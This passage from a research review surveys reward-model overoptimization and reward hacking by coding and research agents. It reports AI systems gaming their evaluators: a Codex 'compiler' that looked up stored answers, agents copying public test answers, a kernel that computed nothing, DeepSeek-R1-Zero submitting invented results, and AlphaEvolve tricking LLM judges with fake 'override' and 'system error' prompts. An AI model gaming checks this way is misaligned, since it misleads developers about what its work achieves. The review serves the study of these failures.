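Curves like these have few points, because each point takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a large reward model and treat its scores as true value. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions.
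2. Have the base policy write pairs of answers, and mark the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.
3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on the comparisons. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, without using the gold model.
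5. Score the resulting outputs with the gold model.

The gold model can score any number of outputs, so researchers can track true value throughout the search and repeat the experiment with many proxies.

### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero for the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

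Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a describes how fast true value rises at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes on the data, not by deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

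For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b), so the curve peaks there at a height of a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) True value returns to the base policy's level at d = a/b, which is twice as far out and takes four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of true value is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where true value peaks at a height of b·d. True value returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

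Small differences between proxies can therefore move the peak a long way. The table applies the best-of-n formula to three hypothetical proxies, all with a = 1.

| b | KL at the peak, nats | Candidates at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Gold score with 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.8 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 6.3 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 11.1 | 180,000 | 1.67 | 1.56 |

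A search through 1,400 candidates is far too long for the proxy with b = 0.30, ideal for the one with b = 0.20 and a little too short for the one with b = 0.15. The point at which more search starts to lower true value differs between reward models, so a developer who wants a limit has to measure it for the reward model in use.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that b falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, for both methods. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped only by reducing b.

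More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

A developer can also replace the evaluator partway through by collecting fresh feedback on the current policy's outputs and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Under their formula, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. Each round would start on a new curve, so k rounds could go k times as far as one before reaching the peak. They didn't test this, and they warn that it can't hold for arbitrarily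 many rounds.

Policy size mattered less than they expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different pattern in creative writing. Their evaluators were language models that read two stories and named the better one. With evaluators that wrote out their reasoning first, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked at around step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended after about 460 steps. With evaluators that gave only an answer, larger policies did better. These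 results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL divergence and not by steps. But they mean that a step limit chosen for a small model may be too high for a large one.

An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is an uncertain guide to where true value peaks. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss, a measure of error on comparisons held back from training, withstand optimization about equally well. Raychev and colleagues found that evaluators that reasoned first were more accurate on held-back pairs of human-written stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the best policy trained with an answer-only evaluator got a higher gold rating. The two kinds of evaluator also differed in how they had been trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. Even within one training run, an evaluator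 with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

In one run with a reasoning evaluator, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the evaluator that was training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. (These are Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons as in chess, and the two scales are separate.)

### Does a KL penalty help?

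Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that is proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. They hope this lets the policy improve without moving far from familiar outputs.

Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. With a penalty, the policy stopped moving sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without one, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

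A strong penalty can also stop the search before it has improved the output much. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models and reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization of a single reward model also made the final policy significantly worse. With several reward models combined cautiously, a penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough. When Raychev and colleagues weakened a similar constraint by a factor of fifty, the highest gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. Their policies had evidently been on the rising part of the curve, where limiting the search lowers quality.

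### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods use no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. It makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a reference copy of the model. The trained model implicitly contains a reward model, since the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become acts as its score.

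Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven settings that controlled how far a model could drift from the reference model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than by a gold model's scores.

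With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with loose KL limits typically peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This dependence on size can be reconciled with the findings of Gao and colleagues, because in these methods a larger model is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models withstand more optimization.

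Methods such as DPO generate no new outputs and consult no evaluator during training, so a count of candidates or evaluator calls would be zero. They can still overoptimize because the preference data cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, which the reference model considers equally likely. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally probable, even if both probabilities are negligible. The model can therefore produce the third answer nearly every time, without any evidence that it is good.

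The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support the finding that true value rises and then falls, but they aren't enough to determine which formula describes the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the implicit scores length alone could explain. Length is easy to exploit because people and language models often favour longer answers. It explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models held close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest features. If so, light optimization can exploit a crude bias more than heavy optimization does. Correcting for length during training didn't eliminate overoptimization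 and may have made it worse, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

### How much search can the data support?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the achievable gain in true value is of the order of

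√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes that the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. There are then two limits on the gain:

- Moving K nats from the base policy can raise average true value by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect evaluator.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They contain no information about any other answer, so choosing among the others is no better than choosing at random. The best of 2M normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2M)).

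The lower of the two limits applies. In the full version, only a fraction p of answers is relevant to any given prompt, so the data limit uses pM instead of M. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy can achieve a gain of this order, even if the comparisons are noisy.

The law implies that data and search should grow together, because more search adds no further gain once K passes the data limit. The upper and lower bounds put this point at different places. With p fixed, they suggest that a hundred times as many comparisons would justify between ten and a hundred times as many candidates in best-of-n. The extra gain would be small. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

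Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. They also approximated KL-penalized reinforcement learning by reweighting the same answers, without training any policies.

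For each amount of data, they took the highest gold score at any length of search. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the proposed law, √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the proposed law. The square root's advantage was clearer with the two larger proxies, at least with noise-free labels. With simulated disagreement, which changed about a third of the labels, the law explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. So the evidence is strong that the peak rises very slowly with more data, but weaker that it follows this exact formula.

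### A decline or a plateau?

Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, the gain stops growing once K exceeds the data limit and never falls, but under the formulas of Gao and colleagues, it peaks and then declines. At four times the KL divergence of the peak, the gain is zero under the best-of-n formula and 61% of its maximum under the reinforcement learning formula, while under the law of Aouad and colleagues it stays at its maximum.

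The plateau occurs in the proof because the proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, the kind of corrected estimate that Smith and Winkler recommended as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. Its scores are right on average even for the answers it ranks highest, so more search may stop helping but can't reduce true value on average. A trained neural network offers no such guarantee. It can overrate answers unlike any in its training data, and Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the network may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

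Aouad and colleagues use only the highest point of each curve in their fits, so their results don't show whether true value declines after that point. They accept, citing Gao and colleagues, that true value eventually falls when a policy keeps optimizing an imperfect proxy. Their law is best read as an estimate of how high the peak can be.

In both lines of work, true value under best-of-n at first grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence and therefore vastly more candidates. In both, a proxy trained on more data can support more search. None of the formulas is reliable far beyond the peak. For example, those of Gao and colleagues fall without limit, which is impossible for a measure with a minimum, such as the share of comparisons won.

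### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also an imperfect evaluator. Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as a prompt in one example. The table shows the answers that best-of-n chose with a small proxy.

| Candidates | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
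| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for this prompt rises and falls repeatedly. The gold model also rates the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. By the experiment's standard, the search through 30,000 candidates succeeded, but a person would say it had been going wrong since the tenth candidate.

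If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, outputs that exploit it count as improvements, and the experiment underestimates exploitation. This is a real risk when both are similar language models and one was trained on the other's labels. Raychev and colleagues found that in one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. In two settings, they had a different language model compare stories from policies trained with answer-only and reasoning evaluators. The gold model had scored the answer-only policies higher, but the new judge chose their stories in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

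Whether a decline appears can depend on the choice of stand-in. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on preferences from people, from a varied pool of simulated annotators with added noise, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. As optimization increased, quality rose and then fell with the human preferences and the noisy pool, but it didn't fall with the single GPT-4 annotator. With that annotator, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the results with people. Yet the annotator agreed with the majority of a group of people about as often as another person did.

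Dubois and colleagues suspect that people's inconsistency worsens the reward model and so contributes to the decline. It can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw a decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim of Khalaf and colleagues that a decline is inevitable. The GPT-4 result contradicts that claim, at least over the range that Dubois and colleagues tested.

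People's judgements are also only a proxy for what a developer wants. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to only appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would also reward the apparent grasp. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

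Test suites differ from reward models in ways that these experiments don't cover. A reward model gives finely graded scores, so search can nearly always find a higher one, and its errors shrink gradually with more data or parameters. A suite of twenty pass/fail tests has a maximum score, and once an output reaches it, search has nothing left to select for. Adding a test that spans a leap day removes one flaw at once and may leave the others unchanged, so there is little reason to expect the smooth changes in a and b that Gao and colleagues measured.

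## Do longer searches by coding and research agents end in more exploitation?

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It usually searches iteratively, taking from ten to hundreds of steps. The most direct evidence on the effect of extra steps comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by researchers at Weco AI. The same team later reprinted that study in full in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which covers a larger set of tasks.

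### Ten steps and a hundred steps

Three models (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) each had 100 steps per task. At every step the model proposed changes, an evaluator scored the result, and a tree-search program chose which version to build on. The agents received only this proxy score, and the researchers held back a second, more realistic evaluation as a check.

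| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor | 10 open-ended problems, such as scheduling and packing |
| Proxy score | Speed of the kernel by itself | Score on a limited set of test cases |
| Held-out check | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel | Score on the full hidden set of cases |
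| Proxy score improved, held-out score did not | 73.8% | 46.8% |

The study counts everything in the last row as reward hacking. The percentages combine results from five versions of the agent, four of which sometimes reviewed their own work for signs of reward hacking. For the version without reviews, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%.

This definition covers both exploitation and ordinary overfitting, in which a solution is tuned to the cases it was tested on and does worse on others. On ALE-Bench, the study equates reward hacking with overfitting to the public cases. On KernelBench, the count includes clear exploits, such as kernels that switch off the gradient calculation that training needs. But it also includes kernels that are faster but make too little difference to overall training time. If an operation takes 2% of training time, a kernel that halves it speeds up training by only about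 1%, which random variation in the timings could hide. The count also includes kernels that failed the held-out evaluation for any reason, even an ordinary bug. The rates are therefore best read as the share of gains that didn't carry over to realistic use.

Zhao and colleagues report results by search length only for KernelBench. The share of tasks where only the proxy score improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. They suggest that most of the real improvements come early and that later steps increasingly select exploits.

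The two percentages are also consistent with longer searches producing more exploitation without making any particular gain less trustworthy, as with the pass/fail evaluator in the first table. A task counts as reward hacking only if the agent improved the proxy score, and a longer search improves it on more tasks. Suppose that four in five improvements fail to carry over, however long the search is. If the share of tasks with any improvement rises from 33% to about 72%, the share that counts as reward hacking rises from 26.4% to 57.8%. The share with a real improvement also rises, from about 7% to 14%.

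Something like this may be happening, because the overall rate of 73.8% is well above the 57.8% that the curve reaches at 100 steps. The two figures would be compatible if the 73.8% counts only tasks on which the proxy score improved and the 57.8% counts all tasks. Showing that later gains are less trustworthy would require comparing gains made early in the search with gains made late.

The models' rankings depended on the benchmark. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%), while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%).

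*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a different kind of search. An algorithm repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness, the program around the model that controls how the agent works, and selected new agents by a numeric grade. The researchers then tested successive agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setting, using the same design as Zhao and colleagues. The selection hadn't used kernel tasks, and later agents exploited them less often than earlier ones. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible, but their result means that a long search against one evaluator doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to exploit another.

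### Programs that pass every test of their parts

SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests combine the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a held-out test may need both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

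Larger tasks had larger gaps. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded) grew by about 27 percentage points. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21).

Task size might matter for a simpler reason than search length, because the visible tests check a much smaller part of a large task. This leaves more room for failure even if the agent searches no harder. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, and those over 25,000 lines have 54. That is roughly one test per 100 lines of the reference solution for the small tasks and one per 840 for the large ones.

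Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each step, which bears more directly on search length, and found that it didn't close as the agents kept working. With two of the three coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the worst gaps often grew too. But under one search strategy, which always keeps the best version so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat. These results are evidence against the idea that an agent will turn a superficial program into a sound one if it has enough time, but they don't establish that more steps generally make the program worse.

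One run shows how a longer search can do harm. Codex was asked to write a C compiler, and at one point it had produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program selected it because of its higher score. If the search had stopped before Codex built the table, it would have returned the genuine compiler.

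Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. This is a false positive, but it looks more like unfinished work than a search for weaknesses in the tests. Such integration failures may also explain why stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the strong ones were better at building a program that worked as a whole.

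Weak tests explain only part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task and hardly moved on several others. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. The added tests helped where the agent could do the work but had received no signal that it was needed.

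They also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, with a public suite of over 900 test programs as its target. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working alone on this task was 55 points, even though their projects were much smaller. Almost all of the supervised compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs. The suite that guided its development couldn't catch these failures because it contained only valid programs.

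### Asking for a higher score again and again

A gap between two scores can have causes other than exploitation. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for exploitation in the agents' code. They asked agents to train predictive models for 34 machine learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle. Each agent could read the training data and a public evaluation set, including the correct answers to that set. A simulated user reported the latest public score after every round and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A private set, hidden from the agents, served as the held-out check.

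They ran 13 agents three times on each task, which gave 1,326 runs. A language model judge read the code from each round and looked for use of the public answers as a shortcut. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of a sample, and most of its errors were exploits it had missed. It found exploitation in 403 runs, or 30%, and on every one of the 34 tasks. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the abstract and results give 403.)

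The code copied the public answers into its predictions in about half of the exploitative rounds and trained a model on them in nearly as many. Training on the answers is less complete cheating, since the extra examples might improve the model slightly, but it still makes the public score meaningless.

A run counts as exploitative if any of its rounds is, so the share of exploitative runs can only grow as rounds are added. Comparing the risk in later rounds with the risk in earlier ones is more informative. OpenAI's GPT models exploited the public answers in 61.0% of their runs, and Anthropic's Claude models did so in 27.3%. If every round carried the same risk of a first exploit, the median first exploit would come at about round 12 for the GPT models and round 14 for the Claude models. The actual medians were 7 and 10. The risk of a first exploit was therefore concentrated in the early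 rounds, and each further round added less. We would expect this pattern if an agent readily exploits some tasks and hardly ever exploits others.

Exploitative runs can even be shorter than honest ones. A GPT model that copied the answers usually got a perfect public score, and the run then ended because there was nothing left to improve. Only 6.8% of the exploitative GPT runs continued to the 30-round limit. An honest run rarely reaches a perfect score, so it would normally use all its rounds, and the longest runs would mostly be honest.

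Two smaller experiments changed the instructions but kept the same evaluator and maximum number of rounds. Each used four agents on three tasks, so there were only 12 runs per setting.

- With mild encouragement from the user, 3 of the 12 runs were exploitative by round 5, and the average first exploit came at round 19.67. With insistent demands, 9 of 12 were exploitative by round 5, and the average was 4.08. Abusive demands had a weaker effect than insistent ones, with 5 of 12.
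- Under the standard instructions, all 12 runs were exploitative. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the public answers, only one was.

Both effects are large even for such small samples. Search length is an especially poor explanation for the second, because the agents had the same number of rounds and the same opportunity to cheat.

Chen and colleagues also found that stronger agents exploited more. They ranked the agents by their best private scores, and after five rounds this ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the agents' rates of exploitation. SpecBench has the opposite result because it mostly measures failures that come from lack of skill. A weak model fails its held-out tests because it can't build the whole program. Exploiting the public answers takes skill, so it can become more common as agents get stronger. An agent has to notice the answers and write working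 code that uses them, and Meta's older LLaMA models almost never did.

### A kernel that computed nothing

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing fast GPU kernels, which Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. It starts from an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and searches as follows:

1. Language models translate the operation into a kernel.
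2. The evaluator runs the kernel and the PyTorch original on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
3. If the outputs match closely enough, the evaluator measures the kernel's speed.
4. The system shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for four new ones.
5. It repeats the last three steps and returns the fastest kernel that passed.

Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with some kernels running at least 50 times as fast. A Twitter user who tested the kernels then helped identify a flaw in the evaluator that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Gareth Halfacree reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that the system had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run.

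The tasks came from KernelBench, and *KernelBench v0.1*, by the Stanford group that maintains it, explains how this kind of exploit works. The evaluator reads the kernel's output from the same area of memory that the reference implementation has used. The correct answer is already there, so a kernel that does nothing appears to have computed it. Such a kernel is also faster than any that does the computation, so it goes to the top of the ranking, like the rare flaw in the earlier calculation. The system then shows it to the models as an example to improve on.

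The search that found this exploit was not especially long. Sakana estimated that each kernel took less than two hours and cost about $15 in model fees. Its published archive contains about 30,600 kernels for the 250 tasks, or roughly 120 per task. The Stanford group lists the exploit among the common patterns it has seen, along with kernels that the program never calls and timing tricks. Drawing 120 candidates made the exploit easier to find, but the main explanation is the weak correctness check, since with a sound one the same search would have had to return a kernel that did some work.

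Sakana apologised and said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Some tasks were faulty. One type required the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always sum to one. The average depends only on the number of outputs, so a kernel can return a constant without calculating the softmax. The answer is right for every input, but the kernel's speed doesn't show whether the model can write a fast softmax.

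In a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all 200 tasks and 1.49 times after they removed those with known loopholes. A few exploits could account for a difference of that size, since two false 100-fold speedups among 200 tasks would raise the average by about 1.

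### When honest improvements run out

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolutionary search over programs, to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The researchers also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

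Many of the loopholes came from replacing a continuous condition with a finite number of checks. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) − 0.5 passes because it equals 0.5 at every whole number, even though it equals −1.5 halfway between them. A finer grid can rule out this function, but other functions can still pass and dip below zero between the new points.

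The first problem the team attempted had a flaw of this type. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and mathematicians had already proved that the score could not exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the system always cheated eventually, by proposing highly irregular functions for which the numerical estimates were badly wrong and the scores impossibly high.

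The word "eventually" suggests that the length of the search mattered here, and a shorter run might have ended with a legitimate function. But on closely related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals, so that the evaluator could calculate the integrals without estimating values between sample points. With this reliable evaluator, a longer search produced better mathematics on one of the problems. A quick run raised the best known lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962, and after several more hours AlphaEvolve had reached 0.961.

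The team also used cheap language models in some evaluations. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that solves a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth about only one of the doors. The program may ask two questions before it opens a door. The cheap models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

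Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy scored only $83 because its convoluted questions confused the models playing the guards. The table shows what AlphaEvolve tried next.

| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked a logically correct but convoluted question | $83 |
| Asked the same thing in clearer words | $93 to $94 |
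| Requested an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Told the guard to answer as the truthful one would | $98 |
| Claimed that a system error required a truthful answer | $103 |
| Announced an override that cancelled the guard's rules | $110 |

The first rewordings were legitimate attempts to make the question easier to understand. They stopped helping at $94, and after that the score rose only through questions that got the guards to abandon their roles. The longer search led to exploitation here because the evaluator gave a perfect solution $83, so any higher score had to come from something other than a better solution. If the guards had been reliable, the honest strategy would have scored $110 within minutes, leaving no room for improvement.

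Something similar happened in another game, where programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could ask simple questions about it to a cheap language model that had been given the answer. After a while, AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model mention the function's formula in its reply, and the best programs competed on how quickly they could trick it. The team closed this loophole by limiting the model to yes-or-no answers, although these were often wrong.

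Judging by the puzzle, a score that keeps rising after honest improvement has become difficult is a better warning sign than the number of steps. An agent faces the same situation when it has run out of ideas and a user demands a higher score. In a preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues, the public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while accuracy on the hidden data stayed near 81%. One of the two models typically began to exploit the public answers in the first or second round. So an agent may stop looking for honest improvements long before they run out, and a developer often doesn't know when they have run out.

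### An earlier example from machine translation

Machine translation researchers met the same problem before coding agents existed. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps the k most promising partial versions at each step. The evaluator is the translation model itself, and the proxy score is the probability it gives to the whole translation. A larger k widens the search and usually finds translations with higher probabilities.

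In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles (2017) found that translation quality improved as they widened the beam, the number of candidates kept during the search, but declined when they widened it further. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne (2019) used an algorithm guaranteed to find the output the model rates most probable. For more than half of the sentences they tested, that output was empty.

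This can happen because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.85, the whole translation has a probability of about 4%, so an empty translation with a probability of 5% scores higher. A narrow beam usually misses the empty translation because stopping immediately is less probable than the most likely first words. The systems had worked well partly because their searches were too limited to find what their evaluator rated highest. Koehn and Knowles found that adjusting the score for length reduced the decline, so a wider search did less damage once the evaluator favoured short sentences less.

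## Does more reinforcement learning make a model exploit evaluators more?

Coding and research agents usually search with fixed weights, so an exploit found on one task has no effect on the next. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a habit learned in training can reappear with other evaluators, including ones not used in training.

### The same model before and after

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for this in eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording sales that don't count. In two others, one of the unit tests requires a wrong answer, so a model whose program passes every test has exploited them. Three of the eight settings involve coding.

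One study compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and a later one that had more reinforcement learning. In three pairs (DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B), the training turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The rate of exploitation rose by 56% in the DeepSeek pair and by up to 170% in the other two. In the fourth pair, two versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, it rose by 32%. The earlier OLMo version had already learned to imitate the reasoning of R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained with reinforcement learning. It may have picked up some of their behavior that way, which a count of its own reinforcement learning updates would leave out.

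On average, exploitation rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301%, to about four times its earlier level, in the coding ones. All of the later models had trained on mathematics and coding problems that a program can check, which may be why coding stands out. Some of the rise is probably skill, though. The earlier models often made little progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't get through a task can't exploit it either. (Letting a model reason for longer on each task had only a weak effect.)

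*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger contrast between two DeepSeek models. The tasks had several steps, such as searching a log for errors or training a small predictive model, and offered shortcuts such as an answer file left near the data. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In one episode where R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a predictive model, it read the script that would check its submission, worked out that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file.

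Skill explains little of this gap, because the two models completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%). But DeepSeek made both from the same pretrained model, training V3 mainly to imitate examples and R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, so V3 is not an earlier version of R1-Zero. Imitation may have taught V3 to avoid shortcuts, in which case reinforcement learning didn't cause the whole difference. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

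The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models showed the same pattern, with more exploitation by those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's rates ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. At Anthropic, however, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the tasks in 3.9% of cases and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

### Why two checkpoints don't give a curve

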